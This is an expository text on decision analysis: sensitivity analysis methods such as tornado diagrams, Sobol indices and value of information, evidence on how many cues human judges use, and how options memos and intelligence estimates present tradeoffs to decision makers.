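Most of the numbers behind a large plan are uncertain, and nobody has time to study them all before choosing. Sensitivity analysis is a set of methods for finding which inputs (the figures and assumptions in a calculation) affect the result most. If only a few do, the planner can study those, and a short summary can name them without misleading the reviewer. The earlier section covered how to set the weights, while this one keeps them fixed and treats the facts as uncertain.

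### Changing one input at a time

In the sewage works example, the pipeline came out €4 million ahead of the new site. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the pipeline's €47 million cost consists of 20 kilometres of pipe at €1.5 million per kilometre, a pumping station at €10 million, and €7 million for land and fees. An engineer gives each uncertain input a low and a high value, then changes one input at a time, holding the others at their expected values, and recalculates the pipeline's lead.

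| Input | Expected | Range | Pipeline's lead over the range (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of pipe (€ million per km) | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.8 | −2 to 10 |
| Cost of the new site (€ million) | 52 | 49 to 56 | 1 to 8 |
| Length of the route (km) | 20 | 19 to 22 | 1 to 5.5 |
| Pumping station (€ million) | 10 | 9 to 11 | 3 to 5 |
| Land and fees (€ million) | 7 | 6.5 to 7.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Analysts draw the last column as horizontal bars with the widest at the top, and call the chart a tornado diagram because of its shape. If a bar crosses zero, that input could reverse the choice by itself. Here only the bar for the price of pipe crosses zero, so a memo might report that the pipeline is the better plan unless pipe costs more than €1.7 million a kilometre.

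That would be wrong. If pipe costs €1.6 million a kilometre, the pipeline still leads by €2 million, and if the route is 22 kilometres long, it leads by €1 million. But if both happen, the pipe costs €35.2 million instead of €30 million, and the new site leads by €1.2 million. The two changes, which the chart shows separately, account for €5 million of the increase. The other €0.2 million is an interaction, an effect that neither change has alone, because the town also pays the higher price on the two extra kilometres.

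Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, point out that a tornado diagram uses only two values of each input, so it can't show an effect that bends between them. A spider diagram plots several values and can show the bend, but it moves every input by the same percentages, although inputs are rarely equally uncertain.

### Shares of the variance

A global sensitivity analysis changes all the inputs together. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, runs the model thousands of times on random draws, and divides the variance of the results among the inputs. The usual measure is the Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an input x and an output y, the first-order index is

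S = variance of (average y for each value of x) / variance of y

If the inputs are independent, S is the share of the variance we could expect to remove by learning x exactly. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice (2025)* says the method is popular partly because of this simple interpretation.

Suppose output = 3A + 2B + C + 0.5D + 0.5E + 0.5F + 0.5G, where the seven inputs are independent and each has a variance of 1. Averaged over the other inputs, the output changes with A as 3A does, and 3A has a variance of 9.

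| Input | Coefficient | Variance it adds | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 0.60 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.27 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| D, E, F and G (each) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The total variance is 15, and A and B account for 13 of it, or 87 percent. They dominate because the calculation squares the coefficients, so A, whose coefficient is six times D's, adds 36 times as much variance. On a tornado diagram of the same model, A and B would make up only 62.5 percent of the total bar length.

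A reviewer who hears that two inputs explain 87 percent of the uncertainty may therefore expect too much from studying them. Learning A and B exactly would reduce the variance to 2. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as the output, would fall from 3.9 to 1.4, which is still more than a third of its original value.

An input can also matter and still have a first-order index of zero. A firm's gain from currency movements is the number of dollars it holds times the change in the exchange rate. Suppose the firm may hold dollars or owe them, the rate may rise or fall, and each input averages zero whatever the value of the other. Fixing either input at any value then leaves an average gain of zero, so both first-order indices are zero, even though the two inputs together determine the gain exactly. A tornado diagram centred on the averages would have two bars of no width, because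 it varies each input while holding the other at zero.

Analysts can catch this with the total index, which also counts every interaction an input takes part in. In the currency example, the total index is 1 for both inputs. Analysts can also add up the first-order indices. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) notes that this sum can't exceed one when the inputs are independent. Any shortfall is due to interactions.

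Business models often multiply inputs, such as quantity and price to get revenue, but the interaction between them is often small. If quantity and price are independent and each has a standard deviation of 30 percent of its average, the interaction accounts for about 4 percent of the variance in revenue. If each has a standard deviation as large as its average, the interaction accounts for a third. One-at-a-time analysis misses this interaction, so it is least reliable when the inputs are most uncertain.

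*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) lists two requirements for Sobol indices, that the inputs be independent and that the output be a single number. If A and B in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the total variance would be 21 instead of 15, and the extra 6 could not be assigned to either input alone. The second requirement matters more for choices with several attributes. The inputs that drive a plan's cost may differ from those that drive the number of deaths, so an analyst has to set weights on cost and deaths before producing a single ranking of inputs.

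### How often analysts use the weaker method

For *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, and took the 20 most cited in each of 19 fields. Discarding papers with no relevant analysis left 280. Of the 280, 34 percent changed one input at a time, 41 percent used a global method, and 25 percent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. The researchers put the share of papers that fail to explore the inputs properly at 42 percent. Changing one input at a time measures effects correctly if the model is linear, but they could confirm linearity in fewer than one paper in ten.

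The sample consists of highly cited papers, which Saltelli and colleagues expect to be at least as rigorous as typical papers in their fields. Saltelli had earlier put the share of erroneous analyses much higher, at 96 percent, according to UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016). Searching a larger set of papers for the names of global methods also finds a smaller share of global analyses than the audit did, but Saltelli and colleagues attribute this to such searches missing simple global analyses, such as plotting the results against each input.

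The possible values of a model's inputs can be treated as a box with one dimension per input. Changing one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where every input is extreme. With ten inputs, all the points this method can reach lie within a ball that fills 0.25 percent of the box. This is less of a problem for a linear model, because its behaviour in the corners follows from the effect of changing each input alone. For other models, it leaves most cases untested.

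Kozlova and Yeomans found a stronger preference for the simple method of changing one input at a time in a narrower field, real options studies, which value the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment. In June 2025 they searched for English-language journal articles that mentioned both real options and sensitivity analysis, and could obtain and use 131. Two thirds used that method, 22 percent changed two inputs at a time, and four papers used a global method.

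Two thirds of the papers also tested only two to five inputs, and 6 percent tested more than ten. Published tornado diagrams are therefore weak evidence that few inputs matter. A chart with four bars, two of them long, may only reflect which four inputs the analyst chose to test.

### What an answer is worth before choosing

An input can have a large effect on a plan's total cost, and so a wide bar on a tornado diagram, without being worth studying. If a rise in the price of concrete adds the same amount to the cost of every sewage plan, it doesn't change how the plans compare. The value of information is how much better the chooser would do, on average, by learning an input before choosing than by choosing now.

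Suppose a project is worth 10 on average, and the alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0. Someone who has to choose now, and who cares only about averages, takes the project. If she could first learn an uncertain input, she would take the project when its expected value was still positive and do nothing otherwise. The information is worth the losses she would avoid. If the input shifts the project's value by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s, the average avoided loss is

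value = s × φ(10/s) − 10 × Φ(−10/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−10/s) is the probability that the project turns out to be worth less than nothing.

| Standard deviation of the input | Chance that learning it changes the choice | Average loss avoided when it does | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 28.5 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 31% | 12.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 16% | 5.3 | 0.83 |
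| 5 | 2.3% | 1.9 | 0.04 |

An input with a standard deviation of 5 has a quarter of the spread of one with 20, but learning it exactly is worth about a hundredth as much. The answer rarely changes the choice, and when it does, it avoids only a small loss. This is one reason few inputs deserve study. These figures are upper limits, since a real study costs money and seldom gives an exact answer.

The result depends on one option being clearly better on average. If the project were worth 0 on average, the same as doing nothing, learning an input would be worth about 0.4 times its standard deviation. That is 8.0 for the wide input and 2.0 for the narrow one, so the input with a quarter of the spread would be worth a quarter as much to learn.

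Small uncertainties can also matter together when none matters alone. Sixteen independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 5, have a combined standard deviation of 20. Learning all sixteen is worth 4.0, while the values of learning each one alone add up to only 0.7. An analyst who checks the inputs one at a time could decide that none is worth studying and miss most of the value.

Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, argue that this measure is better than the usual ones in medicine, which look only at how likely the decision is to change. For example, if a project is worth 0.1 on average and has an input whose standard deviation is 1, learning the input would change the choice 46 percent of the time, more often than in any row of the table, but would be worth only 0.35. Felli and Hazen reanalysed three published problems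 and concluded that the usual measures can greatly overstate how sensitive a decision is. If they are right, fewer inputs deserve study than those measures suggest.

### Do real models have few important inputs?

CovidSim, a simulation of the coronavirus epidemic, influenced British policy in March 2020. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) chose it for that influence in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, so it is one important case, not a representative sample of models. The program has 940 inputs. With help from its developers, the researchers tested 60 of them at some stage and kept 19 for the final analysis, in which they ran the model 3,000 times for each of two versions of a lockdown policy.

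Three inputs accounted for about 50 percent of the variance in predicted deaths under one version and 67 percent under the other. They were the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before isolating cases, and the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. Interactions between inputs accounted for at most 10 to 20 percent. This is good evidence that a few inputs can dominate a very large model, though experts picked the inputs to test. Many of the model's 940 inputs, such as those for vaccination, had no role in the simulations.

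In contrast, *VECMAtk (2020)* tested six inputs of a smaller epidemic model, a simulation of the London borough of Brent, and found that five had a significant effect on deaths during the first twenty days. When someone has already selected six inputs as important, there may be none left to drop.

Engineers have seen a similar pattern in physical experiments. In a factorial experiment, they might test five factors, such as temperature and pressure, at a high and a low setting in all 32 combinations. They can then estimate 31 effects, five for single factors and 26 for combinations of factors. Effect sparsity is the tendency for only a few of these effects to be large. Single factors also tend to have larger effects than combinations, and combinations tend to matter more often when their factors also matter separately. Researchers have examined these tendencies across 113 data sets from published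 factorial experiments. The selection could bias the results in either direction, because engineers test factors they expect to matter, while journals may prefer experiments with a few clear effects. The tendencies make it sensible to test single inputs first, though the currency example shows how this can fail.

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who builds decision models for organisations, makes a bolder claim about business decisions. His method, which the magazine Analytics (2014) describes, calculates the value of information for each uncertain variable. He reports a "measurement inversion", in which organisations put the most effort into measuring what is least worth knowing. This is his account of his own clients, and he sells the method. A commenter on a LessWrong summary of his book, *How to Measure Anything*, offers a simpler explanation. If most of the many things an organisation could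 measure have little value, even a random choice would usually land on something unimportant. If this is right, clients need not be choosing perversely, but it would still be true that few variables are worth measuring.

### Few combinations, many parameters

Biologists who model cells have found that a model's results can depend on only a few combinations of its inputs, even when many of the inputs are important. Suppose the amount of a protein in a cell depends on how fast the cell makes it divided by how fast it breaks down. Measuring the amount determines this ratio, but both rates could be a hundred times higher and the amount would be the same. Only the ratio affects the amount, but both rates are important because changing either one alone changes the ratio.

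Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, call models like this sloppy. They took 17 published models, mostly from the BioModels database, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters, and calculated how much changing various combinations of parameters would affect each model's behaviour. All 17 were sloppy. In all but one, the least important combination had to change more than 1,000 times as much as the most important one to have the same effect.

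The combinations range gradually from important to unimportant, but a few can still account for most of the effect. If the sensitivities of a 48-parameter model were spaced evenly on a log scale across a factor of a million, the top eight combinations would make up about 90 percent of the total. But each combination usually involves many parameters, so an analyst could not turn the top eight into a list of eight things to measure.

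An earlier model of how cells respond to growth factors had 48 parameters, which its builders fitted to 68 data points. The plausible range for every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model made usefully precise predictions, some of which experiments confirmed. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that if scientists measured the parameters directly instead, they would have to measure every one very precisely, because one poorly known parameter could make a prediction vague.

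This weakens the advice to find the few important inputs and study those. In a sloppy model, measuring the overall result may be better. By analogy, the town might learn more from the final cost of similar pipelines than from separate studies of pipe prices, route length and pumping stations.

A fitted model can still fail when people use it for something new. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, found that experiments chosen to pin down the remaining parameters can make omitted mechanisms relevant. The model then has large errors, even though the omissions did no harm before.

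### Ranges and missing inputs

All these methods depend on the ranges people supply. In the seven-input example, if an overconfident analyst gives A a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, A's share of the variance falls from 60 to 27 percent, B's rises to 48 percent, and B now looks like the input to study first.

Hubbard's evidence suggests that this kind of overconfidence is common. By his firm's own figures, people who say they are 90 percent certain may be right less than 60 percent of the time before training, and about half a day of training corrects this for about 80 percent of them. If these figures are roughly right, an untrained expert's stated spread is only about half the true one. In the example of the project worth 10, an input with a stated standard deviation of 5 would really have one of nearly 10, and learning the input's true value would be worth about 0.8 instead of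 0.04.

Saltelli and colleagues suggest that modellers sometimes deliberately narrow input ranges because an honest analysis would show that a plan could lose a great deal as easily as it could gain. They also note that in disputes over regulation, regulated firms tend to exaggerate uncertainty and regulators tend to play it down.

Ranking inputs by variance can miss a rare disaster because, as *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) explains, Sobol indices don't describe the whole distribution of results. Suppose an eighth input is a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100. It adds a variance of about 1, so its index is only 0.06, about the same as C's. But it would cause almost all the outcomes that are more than 20 below the average, and a reviewer would most want to know about those.

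The analysis also can't cover anything missing from the model. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) tests changes to both the numerical inputs and the assumptions of a simulated COVID-19 epidemic. Among the numerical inputs, the transmission rate had the largest effect on the peak of infections. But the model also assumed that people who recover stay immune, which a ranking of the numerical inputs would not have included. When the researchers let immunity fade after 180 days, the peak rose by 22 percent and deaths by about 15,000.

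CovidSim had the same limitation. Edeling and colleagues varied 19 inputs over wide ranges, but recorded British deaths still rose above the model's predictions under one version of the policy. The other version fit better, but still not well. They had held constant the virus's basic reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune) and the hospital admission levels at which restrictions would start and stop. They concluded that the epidemic must also have started earlier than the model assumed. The model's original users had not claimed that it would match deaths in the following months. Still, someone who read only that three inputs explained most of the variance could easily have thought that determining those three would make the forecast reliable.

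## Telling a simple decision from a limited judge

Ranking the five nuclear waste sites by repository cost alone gives the same order as ranking them by all 14 attributes, and anyone can confirm this from the full table. Most people who say a decision came down to a few tradeoffs have no such table. They may be right, or they may have been able to keep only a few attributes in mind.

### Working out which cues a judge uses

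Policy capturing is a way to find out what people weigh without relying on what they say they weigh. A researcher shows a judge many cases described by the same cues, records the judgments, and runs a regression that predicts them from the cues. The regression weights show how much the judgments changed when each cue changed. Dawes's models of the judges are formulas of this kind, so they predict the judge's judgments rather than the actual outcomes.

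The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter that Richards Heuer wrote for intelligence analysts, describes an experiment with stock market analysts. They predicted long-term price growth for 50 securities from cues such as dividend yield and the trend in earnings, then explained how they had weighted the cues in enough detail for someone else to apply the same rules. Regressions of their predictions on the cues described those predictions better than their explanations did. Heuer cites at least eight such studies in various fields, all with this result. Experts overestimated the importance of minor cues and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones.

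Nobody has explained this well. One speculation in the CIA chapter is that people remember considering each factor at some time but don't notice that they seldom consider more than one or two at once.

In a 1988 review of thirty years of policy capturing, Annica and Berndt Brehmer concluded that judges usually rely on few cues. James Shanteau reviewed studies of experts in several professions and found the same, but argued that experts differ from novices in knowing which information is relevant, not in using more of it.

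Shanteau's own work with Ruth Phelps on livestock judges was an exception. When the judges rated pigs from written descriptions that varied 11 characteristics independently, they used 9 to 11 of them. When they rated pigs from photographs, the regressions picked out fewer than three. In real pigs the characteristics are correlated. If heavy pigs are usually also long and wide, a regression may show an effect only for weight even when the judges used all three.

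An experiment with 14 people supports this explanation. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) reports that changing the correlations between cues changed people's standardised weights, which measure each cue in units of its spread, but did not significantly change their raw weights. The number of cues a judge appears to use therefore depends partly on which cases the researcher chose.

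The usual way of reporting these regressions also makes judges look simpler than they are. Suppose a judge uses ten uncorrelated cues with equal spread, and gives each cue 70 percent of the weight of the one before. The top three cues have 68 percent of the total weight but account for 88 percent of the variance in the judgments, because variance depends on the squares of the weights. A researcher could accurately report that three cues explain most of the variance, even though the judge used ten.

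People can also combine several attributes when someone lays them out. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* describes a 2018 study by Brusovansky, Glickman and Usher, in which people chose quickly between two job candidates, each described by three to five attributes with stated weights. The researchers classified 59 percent of the participants as using the full weighted sum and 29 percent as using take-the-best. Those who used the weighted sum were more accurate and no slower.

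There may be no sharp line between these groups. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that designed experiments on choosing with several cues, ran them on 250 people and revised theories to fit the results. In one of the two theories that remained, people weight each cue by its validity raised to a power. A power of 0 gives equal weights, a power of 1 uses the validities as they are, and a high power gives take-the-best.

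In the example of the two construction firms, one cue favored Firm A, with a validity of 0.70, and two favored Firm B, with validities of 0.65 and 0.60. Someone whose power is 6 or lower picks Firm B, and someone whose power is 7 or higher picks Firm A. The experiments did not settle whether this description is right or whether people instead switch between take-the-best and a weighted sum, as the other remaining theory holds.

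### More information, same accuracy

If a judge uses only a few cues, the rest may have been useless, or the judge may have been unable to use them. In the talk *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Slovic (1973) reported early results from a well-known test with eight experienced handicappers, who predict the results of horse races. Each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables he would most want from a list of 88, which included the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record.

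The handicappers then predicted the first five finishers in 40 past races, with the horses' identities hidden. They predicted each race four times, with more of their chosen variables each time, and stated their confidence. Collins notes in *Additional information* that each race had ten horses, so guessing would pick the winner 10 percent of the time.

| Variables per horse | Winners correctly picked | Winners they expected to pick |
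|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 20 | 17% | between the figures for 10 and 40 |
| 40 | 17% | over 30% |

The handicappers judged their own accuracy almost correctly with five variables, but with 40 they expected to be right nearly twice as often as they were. Three of the eight became less accurate as they got more information, two improved and three stayed the same.

The study is small, with eight people each predicting 40 races, or 320 predictions at each step. Chance alone would move the 17 percent by about two points either way, and by more if they all judged the same races, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of two or three points. The handicappers also chose their variables in order of importance, so the last ones they saw were those they expected to help least.

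Another result from the same talk suggests that the later variables may have been useful. According to the text reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), the handicappers judged races a second time, and their rankings were less consistent when they had more information. Inconsistency normally reduces accuracy, so if accuracy stayed the same while inconsistency grew, the extra variables may have contained useful information whose benefit the handicappers' errors cancelled out.

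Other studies have found the same rise in confidence. In an experiment by Stuart Oskamp, described in the CIA chapter, 32 psychologists read a man's case file in four parts and answered 25 questions about his personality after each. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy hardly improved. In three studies, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008, *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*) found that confidence increased more than accuracy as people received more information. In one of these studies, described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), college football experts predicted games without knowing which schools were playing.

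Extra information can even make predictions worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) reports that sports fans betting real money earned less when they knew the teams' names, though they believed the names helped. Collins mentions that people also predicted professional basketball games less accurately when they saw team names as well as performance statistics.

People don't always misuse extra information. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* reports that people who collected more information made better forecasts. They chose how much to collect, so good forecasters may simply be more curious. But in a 1986 experiment that asked people for ranges around uncertain quantities, more information made the predictions more accurate and the ranges wider, which reduced overconfidence. Whether people misuse extra information probably depends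 on how informative it is and what the task requires.

### Why some tradeoffs are hard

The number of attributes is only part of what makes a choice difficult. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, measure the difficulty of comparing two options x and y with this ratio:

ease of comparison = |value of x − value of y| / sum over attributes of |weight × (x's score − y's score)|

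The top of the fraction is the overall difference in value. The bottom adds up the sizes of the differences on each attribute, so advantages and disadvantages don't cancel. If one option dominates the other, nothing cancels in the top either, and the ratio is 1. If large advantages nearly cancel large disadvantages, the ratio is close to 0.

Shubatt and Yang illustrate this with phone plans. Suppose a customer uses 10 gigabytes a month, pays $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte, and is considering two other plans.

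| Alternative plan | Monthly saving | Sum of the differences | Ease of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 a month, $3.45 per gigabyte | $9.95 | $10.05 | 0.99 |
| $32 a month, $1.60 per gigabyte | $7.45 | $49.55 | 0.15 |

Both alternatives save money and differ from the old plan on the same two attributes. The saving from the first is obvious, but the customer has to weigh a much higher monthly fee against much cheaper data to see the saving from the second.

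To test the measure, Shubatt and Yang paid people to choose phone plans with two to four attributes for an imaginary customer with a known budget and data use. The right answer was the plan that cost the customer least, so the researchers could count mistakes. Each participant made 50 choices, ten of them repeats. When one plan almost dominated the other, people changed their answer on about 5 percent of the repeats. When the ratio was lowest, they did so more than four times as often, made more mistakes, took longer and felt less certain. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for how much money was at stake in each choice.

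These participants knew exactly how much each attribute should count, so their mistakes came from combining the attributes, not from uncertainty about their values. A mayor weighing money against swimming days has trouble combining the two and is also unsure how much each should count. The experiments used at most four attributes, so they can't show how many people can handle.

By this measure, a planner can also make a choice easier without making it simpler. Shubatt and Yang give an example with three equally weighted attributes, comparing (10, 7, 9) with (3, 15, 5). The first option is better by 3, and the ease of comparison is 3/19, or 0.16. If someone makes an even swap, replacing the first option with the equally valuable (3, 14, 9), the lead is still 3 but the ratio rises to 0.60. The reviewer finds the new comparison easier because somebody else has already made one of the tradeoffs.

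Two papers from 2026 model what people might do when they don't combine all the attributes, though neither model was tested on people. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) assume that a person notices each attribute with some probability, and derive the choices that would follow from two rules for combining the attributes. The same limit on attention can produce very different behaviour under the two rules. In their example, a person choosing among three options notices one attribute 60 percent of the time and another 90 percent of the time. The person chooses nothing 78 percent of the time under the multiplicative rule, which rewards an option only for ranking first on an attribute, but 25 percent of the time under the additive rule, which also gives credit for ranking second or third.

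Under the multiplicative rule, a person who notices each of ten attributes 90 percent of the time picks an option that is best on all ten only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The rest of the time, the person usually puts off choosing. An experiment could check this prediction.

*A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes that people compare only the largest gain with the largest loss. Under this rule, they accept a new option if its largest gain is more than M times its largest loss, where M measures how unwilling they are to accept a sacrifice. Suppose someone's M is 1.5 and a plan gains 4 on each of two attributes and loses 3 on a third. The plan is 5 points better in total, but the person rejects it because 4 is less than 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. In a simulation of 5,000 pairs of options, this rule selected the new option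 1,928 times and a weighted sum selected it 2,519 times.

A reviewer who decided this way would truthfully say that every decision came down to one gain and one loss. But the simulations show only that the rule differs from a weighted sum and that a statistician could estimate M from someone's choices. They provide no evidence that people use the rule.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The simplest test is to give judges more attributes and see whether outcomes improve. If they do, the shorter list was not enough. A change in the judges' choices proves little, because extra information can change choices just by distracting them, as it may have done with the handicappers.

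If outcomes stay the same, researchers still need to check whether the extra attributes contained useful information. They can fit one formula to the short list and another to the long list, then compare how well the two predict later results not used in the fitting.

| Judge with more attributes | Formula with more attributes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does better | Does better | The short list was not enough, and the judge could use more |
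| Does no better | Does better | The judge could not use what the extra attributes contained |
| Does no better | Does no better | The extra attributes added nothing to the short list |

Psychologists often use Egon Brunswik's lens model to compare judgments with real outcomes. *Determinants of linear judgment* explains that the model treats the two as separate functions of the same cues. A judge is accurate to the extent that the functions match.

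The judges who predicted Illinois students' grades used their information poorly, since weighting the same cues equally gave much better predictions. In Broward County, by contrast, a judge who looked only at age and previous convictions would have predicted just as accurately as one who also used the other five cues.

Slovic's results don't settle which case the handicappers were in, because he compared them only with themselves. His 40 races would not have been enough to find out, since ten horses per race gives 400 horses for 40 weights, or ten per variable, fewer than the 15 or 20 Dawes recommended. But racing records contain thousands of races, so researchers could run the test.

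This test needs an outcome to score decisions against. Shubatt and Yang provided one by telling participants what the customer wanted, but a town choosing between swimming days and money has only the weights it gives them after careful thought.

Another test varies how much the attributes conflict while keeping their number the same. If people can't process more than a few pieces of information, they should look at about the same amount whether or not the attributes conflict. If they adjust their effort to the problem, they should look at more when options that are good on one attribute are bad on another, because that is when shortcuts are most likely to go wrong.

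In 1993 a group of psychologists made this prediction, supported it with a computer simulation, and tracked which information people looked up in two experiments. When the attributes conflicted, people looked at more information and spread their attention more evenly. This is good evidence against a fixed limit, at least for small tables, but it doesn't show that the extra effort was enough. Shubatt and Yang's participants also spent longer on the harder comparisons, but still made more mistakes on them.

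### When ignoring attributes is a good use of attention

Limited attention need not lead to bad decisions. Several economists and psychologists argue that people attend to what is most useful and ignore what matters least. The economist Xavier Gabaix's models of sparse attention, and the related resource-rational models in psychology, formalize this idea by including a penalty for using attention.

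In a simplified version, V is the average loss from ignoring an attribute completely, and c is the cost of studying it fully. Someone who pays it a share m of full attention, between 0 and 1, loses (1 − m)²V from what they miss and spends cm on studying it. The total is lowest when

m = 1 − c/(2V)

or at zero if that number is negative. So a person should ignore an attribute entirely when V is less than half of c.

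Suppose fully studying any one attribute of a sewage plan costs €20,000. The table uses invented figures to compare a town with a village whose plan has a tenth as much at stake.

| Attribute | Average loss from ignoring it, town | Best share of attention, town | Best share of attention, village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | €400,000 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Swimming days | €100,000 | 0.90 | 0 |
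| Smell | €20,000 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Woodland | €12,000 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Road closures | €5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The town should consider four attributes and the village only one, although their lists of attributes are the same and so are the proportions between the losses. This gives another way to test the claim that people spend their attention well, because someone who does should consider more attributes as the stakes rise. A manager who uses three considerations for both a €5,000 purchase and a €500 million merger is probably running into a limit, unless the merger has only three attributes worth studying.

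The argument holds only if people have a rough idea of V before they look, which requires knowing how much the attribute matters and how much the options differ on it. Someone who has never thought of an attribute can't sensibly decide to ignore it, and many business students overlooked objectives that they later ranked among their most important. Sports fans who bet worse when they knew the team names, but believed they bet better, had also misjudged what was worth their attention. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for the limits on their ability to use additional information.

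The formula also treats each attribute separately, so it misses cases where many small omissions favour the same plan.

The conclusion that people drop what matters least holds only if all attributes cost the same to study. Suppose the effect on wildlife has a V of €30,000 but would cost €80,000 to study properly, while the road closures matter one-sixth as much and would cost only €5,000 to check. The best share of attention is then zero for wildlife and one half for the roads. Even someone who allocates attention perfectly will ignore some important things because they cost too much to study. A planner who can study wildlife for €5,000 should give it nearly full attention, so a planner and a reviewer with the same values but different study costs can correctly disagree about how many attributes are worth considering.

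## Writing and reading an options memo

Staff can usually study a plan more easily than the official who must approve it, so they do most of the studying and send up a short paper. The official sees only the options and attributes the staff kept. People who say that large decisions come down to a few tradeoffs often have such papers in mind.

### Decision memos and intelligence estimates

A US presidential decision memo usually states the issue, gives background, lists options with arguments for and against each, notes which officials favour each, and recommends one. In a 2012 New Yorker article based on Barack Obama's memos, Ryan Lizza described decision memos that ended with choices for the president to tick.

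Intelligence papers describe the world and leave policy choices to others. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, publishes papers ranging from quick one-page papers to studies that take months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), an expert at the CIA or another agency drafts the paper, and analysts at about a dozen other agencies comment on it. The longer estimates open with key judgments, a short list of the main conclusions.

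The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, sets the rules for writing these papers in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must state the main message up front, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. They must not shape their conclusions to support a policy, and they must use fixed terms to say how likely something is.

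| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

These bands can be too wide to base a decision on. Suppose a raid would gain 10 if it worked and lose 20 if it failed. It is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above two thirds, but "likely" covers probabilities above and below that.

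Analysts may also state their confidence, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. But it doesn't define "high" or "low" confidence, and agencies have used the terms inconsistently.

Many analysts resist giving numbers, partly because they fear that precision makes guesses look like knowledge and encourages rash decisions. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). People who received probabilities as numbers rather than words were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. However, when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them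 more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating. Numbers therefore seem to help a memo's readers but may make its writer overconfident, though the decisions in the experiments were hypothetical.

Careful wording also helps only people who read it. In October 2002, before Congress voted on war, the intelligence agencies gave it an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The estimate included the State Department analysts' disagreement with part of it. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. A public version dropped many of the qualifications. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring regular checks on whether intelligence papers express uncertainty properly.

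### The President's Daily Brief

The President's Daily Brief is a classified summary of threats and world events. According to The Cipher Brief's *The President's Daily Brief*, it began as a checklist for John F. Kennedy in 1961 and took its present name under Lyndon Johnson in 1964. CIA officers write much of it. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, moved its assembly from the CIA to her own office. A New York Times report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Gabbard moves production of President's Daily Brief from CIA* (2025), quotes an official in her office as saying the move would give the president more "timely and actionable" intelligence. Beth Sanner, who oversaw the brief in Donald Trump's first term, said it would cause inefficiency and mistakes.

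The bigger question was whether Trump was receiving the brief. Politico counted 12 presentations between his inauguration and early May 2025, according to The Cipher Brief. The White House said his national security team kept him constantly informed. Later in May, NBC News reported that Gabbard's staff had discussed turning the brief into a video in the style of Fox News. International Business Times' *Trump Has Taken Fewer Briefings Than Biden and Obama* notes that a spokesperson called this fake news.

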